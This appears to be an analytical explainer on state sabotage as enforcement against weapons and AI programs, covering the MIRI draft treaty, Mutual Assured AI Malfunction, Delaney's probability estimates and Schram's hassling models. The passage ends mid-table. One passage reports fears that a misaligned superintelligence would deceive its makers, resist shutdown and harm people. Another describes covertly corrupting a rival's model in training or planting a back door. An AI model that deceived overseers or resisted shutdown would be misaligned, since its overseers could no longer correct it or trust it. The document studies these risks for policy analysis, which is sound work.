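# Covert sabotage and cyberattack as enforcement against weapons and AI programs

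## What sabotage as enforcement means

In covert sabotage, a state damages a program's equipment, software or supplies, or harms its staff, while hiding or denying its role. States have used it against nuclear weapons programs that they could not stop by agreement and did not want to bomb. Some strategists now propose using or threatening to use the same tools against a state that races towards superintelligence or refuses an international limit on building it. Superintelligence means AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

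Any limit on a dangerous technology needs a way to deal with holdout states, which refuse the limit or accept it and then cheat. This problem is older than AI. Iklé (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection will not deter a violator unless the violator also fears that the consequences will outweigh the gains. A year later he put the point as a question, "after detection—what?"

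*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts 2001) recounts Iklé's pessimism about responses to treaty violations. He expected sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and he expected injured countries to drop them once they interfered with other policies. He thought that restoring the military balance that existed before the treaty would not deter much either, because a violator would be no worse off than at the start if caught and better off if not. Harsher punishment might work, but the countries imposing it would have to spend more on defense and accept a faster arms race. Roberts adds that treaties with many members create another difficulty, because most members may not feel threatened by a violation. Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian states took little interest in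 Iraq's.

Sabotage is an option between economic or diplomatic pressure and bombing, which may start a war. For AI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the plainest attempt to write this down. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead the coalition. Under Article XII, members would normally begin with trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, and credible evidence pointed to a superintelligence project, a member could take "Protective Actions": cyber operations to sabotage the work, seizure of chips, or military strikes on the hardware. The article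 applies to states whether or not they signed the treaty. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

### Between espionage and open attack

Sabotage is surprisingly hard to pin down. CNA (2021), an American defense research organization, went through US military doctrine and found no common definition. The Lieber Institute's *Intelligence Wars* cites a 1958 commentary on the Geneva Conventions that found none in international law either. (Spying has one. The Lieber Institute's *Sabotage in Law* quotes a version from 1874.)

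*Sand in the gears* (Rovner, Cormac and Maschmeyer, 2025) describes sabotage as a way of worsening friction, the ordinary technical faults, delays and quarrels in every organization. A saboteur gets inside and adds to these problems until the organization performs badly and its people stop trusting the machines or each other. A spy also has to get in unnoticed, but wants to stay hidden and keep collecting intelligence, whereas a saboteur causes damage that the victim eventually sees. Sabotage and spying can therefore interfere with each other, since a wrecked machine may lead investigators to the agent who was supplying the intelligence. Sabotage also depends on the defender not knowing what is happening, while an army can overwhelm a defender who knows exactly what is happening.

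States have relied on three tools against weapons programs. Cyber sabotage uses malicious software to make equipment fail, as when the Stuxnet virus damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Killing scientists removes people whose knowledge a program needs and frightens those who remain. Intercepting or tampering with shipments keeps usable supplies from reaching a program, as when Israel reportedly planted explosives on an Iraq-bound reactor core in a French port.

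An act is deniable if whoever did it can refuse to admit it, even if many people suspect them, so deniability is weaker than secrecy. Rovner and colleagues call an operation "clandestine" if it leaves the victim nothing to notice, and "covert" if the victim may see the damage but cannot establish who did it. *Crisis of Secrecy* (de Buchet, 2025) reports that the scholars Richard Aldrich and Rory Cormac also distinguish plausibly deniable operations, which are neither apparent nor acknowledged, from implausibly deniable ones, which are apparent but unacknowledged.

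Attackers deny even obvious sabotage partly because denial lets them show their reach without forcing a public confrontation. The victim may also prefer silence, since a public accusation creates pressure to retaliate, and a quiet repair gives it time to study the attacker's methods. Still, Rovner and colleagues warn against reading a deliberate signal into every exposed operation, since some saboteurs are just careless.

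Secrecy also limits what sabotage can do. An operation big enough to matter strategically runs a high risk of discovery before it takes effect, and one small enough to stay hidden will probably have too little effect. Rovner and colleagues conclude that sabotage rarely achieves much alone and works best in support of sanctions, diplomacy or force. They compared well-known cases across several fields of scholarship, so their evidence leaves out operations that were never discovered. Even so, the trade-off between scale and secrecy seems hard to avoid.

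### Denial, deterrence and enforcement

Writers on AI tend to run together three uses of sabotage that need different things to succeed.

Denial means stopping the program directly. The target does not need to know about the attack, and keeping it secret may be better, because the target will waste months looking for a fault in its own work. The measure of success is the time the program loses.

Deterrence means threatening to stop a program so that the other state never starts it. The target has to know about the threat and believe it. According to the Atlantic Council, deterrence has by definition failed if the threatening state ends up using force. A threat meant to change what a state is already doing is called compellence in the tradition that the US Army War College's *Legacies Worth Considering* describes. The difference matters for AI because the leading projects are already running.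 A state that backs down under compellence does so in public and, unlike a deterred state, can't pretend it never wanted the program.

Denial is different from "deterrence by denial", a phrase that the Royal Australian Navy's *Deterrence by Denial* (2025) traces to 1960. Deterrence by denial means discouraging a move by making it look unlikely to succeed, while deterrence by punishment means threatening to retaliate for it. A threat to ruin a rival's AI project is mostly deterrence by denial, since the rival expects to lose the project and not its cities. Denial itself is the act of ruining the project, not the threat to do so. *Beyond deterrence* (2023) argues for studying denial separately because the power to deny matters during a war as well as before one.

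Enforcement means upholding an agreed rule. It also requires a way to decide that a state has broken the rule and a point at which the action ends. Scher and colleagues try to supply all three. Under their proposal, an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, can rule that a state has broken the agreement and recommend action. The state that acts must publish its purpose, targets and conditions for stopping. It may not use the action to annex territory or change a government. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews each action afterwards.

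Two features of the draft can make enforcement hard to distinguish from ordinary sabotage. A member may act on credible evidence without waiting for the council, so the judgment can come after the damage. The draft also allows action against a state that never signed it, and to that state's government, enforcement will look like rivals wrecking its industry. Unusually for sabotage, the publication rule requires members to acknowledge what they prepared in secret as soon as security permits, so a government that wanted to keep denying its role could not comply.

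Some people judge sabotage differently depending on whether it enforces an agreed rule. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compared four futures for AI, including one in which states hold back AI development by threatening to sabotage each other. They rated the risk of war in that future as high and its stability as ambiguous, and rated the risk of war under a coordinated halt as low. These ratings are their own judgments, not the output of a model. Six months later, both put their names to the draft treaty that includes cyber sabotage in its enforcement article. The two positions are consistent, because they object to a standoff that relies on sabotage alone but accept sabotage as the last resort of an agreement that most states support.

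### Preventive attack and the escalation ladder

A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, while a pre-emptive attack aims to stop an assault that is about to come. Scher and colleagues invoke the right of self-defense in the UN Charter and write of "pre-emptive actions", but much of what they would allow is preventive by this distinction, because it responds to what a finished AI might do and doesn't require an attack to be imminent.

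States have gone to war before because they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, but it is unclear whether they would do so over AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons for doubt. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not eliminate the rival's program. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, also both have nuclear weapons, which makes it hard to imagine either starting a war over an activity that looks harmless. As a counterexample, the paper cites the Cuban missile crisis, when Washington risked nuclear war over a shift in the balance of power. Rendall and his coauthors think a preventive attack would be most likely if the other side's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves.

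Covert sabotage is attractive because it seems to offer prevention with fewer drawbacks. Strategists rank hostile acts on an escalation ladder, which rises from espionage through deniable sabotage, open cyberattack and kinetic strikes (physical attacks with bombs, missiles or drones) to war. A red line is a limit, announced or merely understood, that brings a response when crossed. Using a single ladder assumes that both sides rank the acts in the same order. The state that caused a power failure at a data center might see it as a modest warning, while the state that suffered it might see it as the start of a war. Rovner and colleagues suspect that sabotage contributes to escalation in some cases and reduces tension in others, and say that research on when each happens has barely begun.

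### What a frontier AI project consists of

A frontier AI project is an effort to build the most capable AI systems. Its most conspicuous part is compute, the specialized chips and the capacity they provide. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of sixteen H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, at about $500,000. A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan. The chips sit in data centers, which need a great deal of electricity and very fast links between machines. Power consumption is one clue that might help an outsider find a hidden site.

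In a training run, chips work for weeks or months to turn data into a model. A run's size is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations. The draft treaty would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴. A run produces the model's weights, the hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers that make up the finished model. The weights are stored as a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model on other chips, so destroying the original data center after the run has ended may come too late. Scher and colleagues therefore want to stop dangerous systems before they are trained.

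Scher and colleagues guess that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance AI research. These people matter more than the hardware alone would suggest, because better methods reduce the hardware a project needs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that held, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and a training run that now fills a large data center would fit in a far smaller and less visible one.

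### Why a government might want to stop one

One fear is that the rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get its way across all forms of power and to keep that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that AI can deliver this, since the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from nuclear retaliation to a level it could accept. But a government may act on the fear anyway if it believes its survival is at stake. Patell and Guest add that a government might hold back because it is unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the rival is on course to get it, or whether the rival would use it to crush anyone. They note that researchers disagree widely about how likely preventive conflict is.

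The other fear is that nobody stays in control of AI. A modern AI's behavior emerges from training rather than line-by-line programming, and engineers cannot determine its goals by inspecting its weights. Rendall and colleagues worry that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would deceive its makers, resist shutdown and harm people as a by-product of pursuing those goals. They see the large role that coding agents already play in AI engineering as a possible early stage of AI speeding up its own development.

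These fears lead to different policies. A government that fears only a rival's success can sabotage the rival and continue its own project. But if it fears loss of control, it has to worry about every project, including its own and its allies', and sabotage abroad makes little sense unless it also stops its own work.

### Where the positions part

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that states will hold back from a bid for AI dominance if they expect rivals to sabotage it, a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Others see covert action as a substitute for war that can slow a holdout state when sanctions have failed and the consequences of airstrikes would be too severe. Critics reply that sabotage makes war and racing more likely, since a state that expects it has reason to hide its project, harden it against attack and hurry.

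Some of this disagreement is about degree. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis, who helped write the draft treaty, agrees with how the MAIM proposal frames the strategic situation but thinks the regime is unlikely to be effective or stable. Much of the rest is about facts. People disagree about how long sabotage has delayed centrifuge programs, how long it could delay an AI project, and whether a state's threats can deter when it won't admit to earlier attacks. They also disagree about whether rivals can detect a dangerous project in time, which is the main doubt raised in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, and whether a government that discovers sabotage will slow down, bargain, bury its facilities deeper or retaliate.

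## The case that the threat of sabotage deters a race to superintelligence

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies. Besides deterrence, they want governments to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to stay competitive in chips, weapons and the wider economy.

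The argument that sabotage deters a race opposes an earlier plan for an American "Manhattan Project" that would build superintelligence first and dictate terms to other countries. In *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), a podcast interview, Hendrycks said the United States could no longer count on a large lead over China. He also thought nobody could hide such a project, since satellites would detect a trillion-dollar data center in the desert and people would notice several hundred top researchers disappearing. If rivals can see a project and have good reason to fear it, they will probably try to stop it.

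### Why states would threaten sabotage

The argument starts from a dilemma described in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*. A state that builds superintelligence will either control it, which threatens its rivals, or lose control of it, which threatens everyone. Rivals have a reason to stop the project in both cases, so governments that disagree about whether AI can be controlled can still both decide to stop it.

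Hendrycks told Frazier that a controlled superintelligence might, for example, make the oceans transparent enough to find nuclear submarines, track mobile missile launchers, or design a missile defense that works. Any of these would weaken a rival's second strike, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and Khoja put less weight on any single weapon than on how fast the leader could keep producing new ones. They don't think promises would help, because Russia, for example, would not be reassured if the United States said its superintelligence was for peaceful use.

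Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the danger to come through an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. Hendrycks guessed in the interview that OpenAI had about 200 researchers. If an AI could do their job, the company could run 100,000 copies of it around the clock at a hundred times human speed. This scenario leaves out the computing power that the copies and their experiments would need, but even a much weaker version might turn a lead of a few months into one that rivals could never close. Loss of control also seems most likely during a recursion, since humans would supervise very little of the work. Both halves of the dilemma therefore involve an intelligence recursion, and the three single it out as the thing to deter.

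Deterrence requires more than fear, so the argument also holds that AI projects are easier to disrupt than to protect. Hendrycks and Khoja point to huge, hot data centers that are hard to bury, lax security at most labs, and a fragile supply chain for the best chips. Fixing these weaknesses would take years and slow down whoever tried. As an example, Hendrycks said that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the top researchers at American labs, and that a lab that dismissed them for security reasons would wreck its own competitiveness.

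States that fear a rival's AI project and can sabotage it will threaten to do so. Barnett and Scher think such threats could become the default without anyone designing it, provided that sabotage is easy enough. Anyone trying to monopolize superintelligence would then have to assume that a rival will disable the project before it is finished. They could hold back, or spend a fortune and lose the project. Barnett and Scher describe the result as self-policing, in which countries avoid provocative AI development and no sabotage is needed.

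States that held back would give up the attempt to get superintelligence first and alone, but they would not halt AI development. Hendrycks expects companies to keep moving as fast as they can and states to keep competing over robots, drones and chips. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) contrasts mutual deterrence, which slows both states, with an ordinary race, in which each state tries to slow its rival while speeding itself up.

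The same paper points out that much of the argument for MAIM depends on a form of defensive realism, the theory that states care first about survival and security. Such a state gives up a bid for dominance if the bid makes it less safe, but a state that wants dominance for its own sake may accept a high risk of sabotage, or even of war, for a chance at it.

### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call any attack that disables a rival's AI project a maiming attack. They arrange the possible acts on a five-rung ladder, with espionage at the bottom.

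Espionage does no damage itself, but all the more aggressive steps on the escalation ladder depend on it, because a state that doesn't know what its rival is building can't tell when to act. Hendrycks thinks China has little left to do to spy on American AI companies. He called them basically an open book and said that one undisclosed flaw in their office chat software would expose most of what goes on inside them. He wanted the United States to get better at spying on foreign AI projects.

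Covert sabotage might mean corrupting a model during training so that it performs worse than its developer expected. Training runs often disappoint for innocent reasons, so the developer may suspect nothing. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds that a state might get some of the benefit by merely claiming to have planted a back door in a rival's model. If the rival's generals can't rule out a back door, they can't trust the model with anything important.

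In an overt cyberattack, the attacker doesn't try to hide the damage. Hendrycks's example was disabling the power plant that supplies a data center. Such an attack stops the work at once and makes clear to the other side that somebody objects to it. The hope is that it is not severe enough to start a war. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has since considered this option too. CNAS (2026) examines what would follow for the United States and China if artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at human level across most tasks, arrived, but takes no position on whether it will. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, the report's author, Jacob Stokes, writes that the trailing state could try to sabotage the leader's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might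 not provoke large-scale retaliation". Stokes also wants the United States to prepare for possible strikes on Chinese data centers.

Kinetic strikes come next, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treat them as a last resort. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that such strikes would be "pretty needless" if states had good enough cyber tools. According to Delaney, China in particular has reason to avoid them because it apparently can't show that a long-range missile launched at the United States carries no nuclear warhead. Washington might therefore mistake a conventional strike on a data center for the start of a nuclear war.

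The top rung of the ladder, broader hostilities, covers threats to targets other than the AI project. A state that can't reach its rival's data centers may still be able to hurt the rival elsewhere. This possibility makes the lower rungs more frightening, because even a well-protected project doesn't put its owner out of danger.

Delaney adds more steps to the ladder. Between cyberattacks and missiles he places unattributed physical sabotage, such as hiring local criminals to cut cables, and the repeated killing of leading researchers. Above conventional missiles he places tactical nuclear strikes and a high-altitude nuclear explosion that would burn out electronics across a continent. He thinks China is much less likely to use the methods at the top of the ladder than those at the bottom.

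A state doesn't have to start with small attacks, but Hendrycks and Khoja see an advantage in doing so. Small attacks show growing discomfort and a willingness to go further, which gives the other government time to negotiate. If that government refuses to talk and starts fortifying its facilities, its rivals learn something about its intentions before they have done anything drastic.

### Measures to keep the standoff stable

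Without some agreed practices, Hendrycks and Khoja expect frightened governments to attack early and on poor information, which they call "unstructured preemption". *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes several ways to avoid this.

Governments would first make the escalation ladder clear to each other, so that each side knows what the other might do, what would provoke it, and how far a given act is from war. Hendrycks and Khoja want continuing talks on this, because the activities that worry governments will change as the technology does.

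Hendrycks recommends building data centers far from cities, and compares this to "city avoidance" in nuclear strategy, when planners began to aim missiles at military bases instead of populations. If a data center shares a power plant with a city, an attack on the plant also cuts off power to homes and hospitals, which makes it much harder for the victim to respond calmly. A remote site with its own power supply allows a narrower attack. Hendrycks also wants states to build up their cyber capabilities against data centers and the power plants around them, so that a government that decided to act would not have to use missiles.

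The oddest proposal is that states should not fortify their AI projects. The model is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep their missile defenses very limited. If one side had been able to block a retaliatory strike, it might have been tempted to attack first, so each accepted its own vulnerability in exchange for the other's. Under MAIM, states would leave their AI projects open to disruption for a similar reason. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, a missile strike would be the only remaining threat and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. A frightened rival would then have to choose between doing nothing and going to war.

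This is hard to reconcile with another part of the strategy. The Center for AI Safety's summary says that companies should guard model weights like classified intelligence, to keep them from terrorists. A lab would therefore need security that stops terrorist groups but still lets in Chinese or American intelligence agencies. That is possible in principle, because the agencies are more skilled. But a lab can't easily choose who exploits a weakness, and the gap in skill may shrink as AI makes hacking easier.

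Inspection would reduce the need to spy. Hendrycks cites the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other's unarmed surveillance aircraft fly over their territory. For AI, he and Khoja mention verifying the location of chips and using AI to help inspect data centers. Inspectors would mainly need to distinguish a project heading for an intelligence recursion from a data center that answers customers' questions, so that a rival did not attack the wrong one. Joint off-switches would go further by giving states a way, agreed in advance, to halt a dangerous project without breaking in.

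The last measure is for governments to track advanced AI chips and stop smuggling. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose it because deterrence won't work on everyone. A terrorist group with no territory and little interest in its own survival may not care whether somebody sabotages its project. Hendrycks thinks China and the United States could cooperate on chip controls, because neither gains from giving such groups the means to make biological weapons. Chips that cost $30,000 or more each are also easier to track than software.

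A government needs no one's agreement to move its data centers, improve its spying or announce what it would do. Inspection and off-switches need a rival's consent. Restraint on fortification does too in practice, since few governments would leave their own projects exposed while a rival protected its projects. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the minimal version, without verification, is less stable.

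### A description and a stopgap

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that they are describing a dynamic and do not advocate attacks. In their account, states already have the motive and the means to sabotage each other, and their proposals are meant to make the result less dangerous. In March 2025 Hendrycks added that he was describing where the world might be later, and that Chinese officials were probably not yet thinking in these terms.

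The distinction between forecasting sabotage and recommending it is real but somewhat weak here, because recommending better cyber tools for disabling data centers, and defenses weak enough for those tools to work, goes beyond forecasting. Hendrycks and Khoja later went further, arguing that a bid for total dominance is itself the aggression, so threatening to sabotage it counts as self-defense.

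MAIM is supposed to hold off superintelligence "for some years", until states can move to an arrangement they can verify. Hendrycks said states might eventually permit superintelligence under more agreeable conditions, such as a multilateral project and clear sharing of the benefits. Deterrence would help states reach a verifiable arrangement because, although they have little reason to accept inspectors today, a government that fears sabotage might prefer an inspection that clears its project to a mistaken attack. This incentive seems plausible to me, though nobody has yet seen a government accept AI inspections for that reason.

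### How MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction

Hendrycks chose the acronym MAIM to allude to MAD, mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Both depend on each side being vulnerable to the other, but they work differently.

MAD relies on the threat to retaliate after an attack with weapons both sides already have, whereas MAIM relies on disabling a project before it produces the weapon. Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption, although most of it would usually be called prevention. They compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear program. The comparison is strange for a theory of deterrence, because the United States ended up using force against Iran.

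MAD requires that enough of a country's missiles survive a first strike, and the threat is as good next year as it is today. But under MAIM, sabotage has to succeed before the rival finishes building a working superintelligence. After that, the threat may be worthless, so a government that hesitates can lose its chance for good.

Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM does not depend on attribution. A nuclear power has to know who attacked it before it can retaliate, but a state considering a bid for superintelligence can be deterred just by believing that somebody will probably ruin the project.

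The stakes of carrying out the threat also differ. A leader who launches nuclear missiles at another nuclear power invites the destruction of his own country, which makes the threat terrifying but hard to believe. The threat of a cyberattack on a data center is much less terrifying and much more believable, and an attack that fails can be tried again, unlike a nuclear exchange. Hendrycks and Khoja regard the parallel with MAD as a teaching aid and want readers to judge MAIM on the features of AI. They add that MAD has held up even though several of its assumptions did not fully hold in practice.

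### Delaney's three premises

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, has restated the argument in a form that is easier to test. For simplicity he makes the United States the leader and China the saboteur, though he notes that Russia may have more reason to attack, since it can't otherwise compete in AI. The argument then needs three things to be true:

1. China expects to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence. By this Delaney means that the Communist Party falls or that China stops being a great power.
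2. Given that fear, China attacks American AI development and delays it by at least six months.
3. Given both, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war.

He puts about 70% on China fearing an American superintelligence. China watches American AI closely, and a superintelligence that escaped control would be no better for China than one the United States controlled. But even a superintelligence might fail to neutralize every Chinese nuclear weapon, and influential people in China seem more doubtful than Americans that current methods will lead to superintelligence.

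He estimates the probability of the attack at about 60%. Governments will take large risks to keep their sovereignty, and the United States would struggle to make a promise that would still bind it once it was dominant. But China might hold back because it fears American retaliation or expects to catch up quickly by stealing model weights.

The estimated chance that the United States would retreat is also about 60%. The American public would rather avoid a nuclear war than dominate the world, and China might offer to limit its own AI in exchange. But hawks could portray a compromise as submission, or the United States could keep developing AI in protected or scattered facilities.

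Multiplying the three gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about 25%. Delaney reads this as the chance that such dynamics slow AI by six months or more. Only the top row below uses his numbers. The other rows show how the result changes with different numbers.

| Case | China's fear | China's attack | US retreat | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney's estimates | 70% | 60% | 60% | 25% |
| China certain to feel threatened | 100% | 60% | 60% | 36% |
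| China certain to attack effectively | 70% | 100% | 60% | 42% |
| US certain to back down | 70% | 60% | 100% | 42% |
| China half as likely to feel threatened | 35% | 60% | 60% | 13% |
| All three at 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 51% |

Even if any one of the three premises were certain, the product of their probabilities would still be below one half. Someone who thinks MAIM will probably work has to be fairly confident, at about 80%, of each premise.

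Changing one number at a time can mislead, because the premises affect each other. Delaney points out that China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation. Suppose a convincing promise from Washington to retaliate cut the chance of American retreat to 30%. With the other numbers fixed, the product would be about 13%. If the promise also cut the chance of a Chinese attack to 40%, the product would be about 8%.

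The attack premise already includes a delay of six months, so on Delaney's numbers the chance of such a delay is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, whether or not the United States then backs down. The 25% is the chance of a delay followed by an American retreat. If the threat deterred the United States from racing and China never attacked, the attack premise would be false, even though this is the outcome Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope for. Delaney recognizes that the United States might choose not to race, or at least not visibly, if it expected to lose, but he gives that outcome no weight in his multiplication. His figure is better read as the chance that attacks would force a retreat than as the chance that threats would prevent a race.

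Other people estimate these probabilities very differently. One reader who commented on Delaney's essay gave 90% for China's fear, 95% for low-level attacks and 70% for American retreat, which multiply to about 60%. But this reader also doubted that low-level attacks would slow the United States much, so the 60% isn't the probability of a six-month delay. Replacing the 95% with the reader's 20% for direct strikes lowers the product to about 13%, slightly less than the 17% given in the comment. Another reader thought 70% was far too high for China's fear, because elderly party leaders would find the idea outlandish and Chinese technology firms would always assure them that they were only a little behind.

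### Forecast and recommendation

Delaney separates two claims that *Superintelligence Strategy* makes together. Descriptive MAIM is the forecast that threats or attacks will keep the United States from developing superintelligence alone. Normative MAIM is the claim that the safest likely path is for the United States and China to advance slowly together under the continuing threat of sabotage, and that people should try to bring this about. A person can accept either claim without the other, for example by expecting China to attack but thinking that would be a disaster.

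Delaney judges the recommendation by comparing three outcomes. In the first, sabotage escalates into nuclear war. In the second, the United States and China negotiate a long slowdown. The value of that outcome depends on the chance that the extra time makes AI safe and on how good a future shared with China would be. In the third, China never attacks and the United States races ahead, which leaves less time for safety and leads to a future that the United States dominates.

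A simple calculation shows how these judgments trade off. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a slowdown raises the chance of making superintelligence safe from 50% to 70%, that the shared future and the American one are equally good, and that nuclear war is as bad as losing control of AI. The standoff is then better than the race if its chance of ending in nuclear war is below about 29%, since 0.71 × 0.7 is roughly 0.5. If the slowdown raised the chance of safety only to 55%, the limit would fall to about 9%. Someone who cares a great deal about who dominates the future, or thinks losing control of AI is far worse than nuclear war, would get different limits.

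Whether someone prefers the standoff or an American race affects which policies they should support. Delaney says that someone who prefers the standoff should want data centers at remote sites and should not want the highest grade of cybersecurity, which is meant to keep out the most capable states. They would also try to make China more aware of the danger and have governments plan how to halt a rival's project. Someone who prefers an American race should want hardened data centers, training spread over many sites, a credible threat of severe retaliation, and assurances to China that the United States won't use its lead to crush it. Both should want research on verification, which makes a pause easier to enforce, and on making AI safe, which makes a pause shorter.

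## The case for sabotage as a substitute for war against a state that refuses limits

A threat of sabotage can fail if the other government thinks the program is worth the risk or doubts that anyone will act. States that consider the limit vital must then accept the program, go to war over it, or find something in between. Supporters of covert action argue that it is often the least violent option, because a government that can slow a program has less reason to bomb it.

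Israel has acted on this idea for decades. INSS (2023), an Israeli security research institute, describes its earlier preventive operations as covert or limited to a single action. In the early 1960s the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, used letter bombs, hostile press stories and lobbying of the German government against German scientists who were developing missiles in Egypt. Israeli aircraft destroyed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007. Finkel (2024) classes the raid on Iraq as a preventive strike, a small operation "well below the threshold of war" that aims to delay a threat, though the target may place that threshold elsewhere.

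### How a small attack can prevent a war

In *Hassling*, the political scientist Peter Schram (2021) uses a formal model to argue that low-level military operations can prevent a larger war, though scholars have tended to regard them as destabilizing. He defines hassling as the limited use of destructive military means to blunt a shift in power, so that the two sides can keep bargaining. This definition covers overt air raids as well as secret computer viruses, so the theory supports limited action in general and gives no special reason for secrecy.

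The model has two states. One is rising, perhaps because it is building a nuclear weapon. The other can accept the rise, go to war before it is complete, or hassle. War wastes lives and money, so some peaceful division of whatever the two states dispute would leave both better off than fighting. But the rising state can't make a binding promise. It would offer generous future terms to avoid a war today, and its rival knows that nothing will hold it to those terms once it is stronger. Hassling eases this problem by reducing the future imbalance of power between them.

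Suppose the declining state now has a 0.7 share of whatever is in dispute and would have 0.3 after its rival's unchecked rise. War today is worth 0.4 to it, so it would rather fight than wait. Now suppose it can use sabotage, which lowers its payoff by 0.03. If the sabotage halves the rise, the state keeps a share of 0.5 and ends up with 0.47, which is better than war. If the sabotage cuts the rise by only a quarter, the state keeps 0.4, ends up with 0.37, and chooses war. The break-even point is a cut of about a third.

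The rising state could respond to the sabotage by going to war. If war is worth 0.45 to the rising state, it also does better by tolerating the sabotage, which leaves it with 0.5.

These figures apply only if the sabotage works. Suppose it halves the rise with some probability and otherwise does nothing. If the declining state learns of a failure while it can still go to war, trying sabotage first is worthwhile as long as the chance of success is above 30%. If it learns too late, the chance has to be above 65%. A government trying to stop superintelligence could easily learn too late, because a finished system might make a later attack useless. The cut is also permanent in this example. Sabotage that only postpones the rise has to be repeated, at a further cost each time.

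Whether sabotage reduces violence depends on what the government would have done without it. If war were worth only 0.2 to the declining state, then without sabotage it would accept its rival's rise, which is worth 0.3 to it. It would still prefer sabotage, at 0.47, but the sabotage would then replace peace rather than war. Governments sometimes decide that war is worth very little. Levy, a scholar of preventive war, recounts an argument that British leaders rejected military action against Germany in 1936 partly because they feared it would not solve their security problems and would leave an unstable, illegitimate order. War between the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons, might be worth even less. This seems to me the weakest point in the case for sabotage as a substitute for war over AI, at least between those two countries.

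Liu (2021), in *Hassling as Money Burning*, offers a different explanation, that hassling lowers the spoils of war and so leaves the declining state with less to gain by starting one. Both states would like to stop hassling for good, but they know that stopping might lead to a preventive war, because the rising state can't offer enough to appease its rival. On this view, attacks that barely delay a program could still help keep the peace, but they would do little to prevent superintelligence.

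### Why better sabotage can backfire

Schram (2020) finds in *When Deterrence Fails* that a state can end up worse off when it becomes better at hassling. In this model, the rising state chooses how much to invest in its program without knowing exactly how well its rival can hassle, so it can't tell how fast it can rise before provoking an attack. Improving the rival's tools can lead to more hassling, more war, or a program that ends up stronger.

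One reason is that the rising state becomes bolder. If investing 10% more in a program makes war 10% more likely, the rising state may hold back. But if its rival has good ways of hassling it, the rival will usually do that instead of going to war. Investing 90% more might then make war only 10% more likely, so the rising state goes ahead.

Schram applies this to Iraq. In 1998 the United States bombed Iraqi weapons facilities for four days after Iraq turned away weapons inspectors. Saddam Hussein may have concluded that the likely punishment for further defiance was another short bombing campaign. He kept obstructing inspectors, and in 2003 the United States invaded. Schram suggests that Saddam might have been frightened into being more open if the United States had been less capable of limited strikes. This interpretation of his thinking can't be tested, but it fits the odd fact that he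 took such risks for a weapons program that was actually limited.

The other reason is that the hassling state becomes easier to predict. A state can sometimes get its way by bluffing, as long as its rival thinks it might go to war. If everyone can see that it has a good way of hassling, the rival may conclude that it would hassle rather than fight, and the bluff stops working. Schram shows that, for a broad class of models, better hassling can cause this kind of failure only through boldness and predictability.

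The first effect appears even in a simplified example that leaves out the uncertainty in Schram's model. The numbers are again invented. The rising state can choose a modest program, which would leave the declining state with 0.5, or a full one, which would leave it with 0.3. War is worth 0.4 to the declining state and 0.45 to the rising one. Sabotage uses up 0.03 and cuts either program by 40%.

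| Rival's options | Program | Rival's best response | Declining state gets | Rising state gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or fight | Modest | Accept | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Accept or fight | Full | Fight | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Accept, fight or sabotage | Modest | Sabotage | 0.55 | 0.42 |
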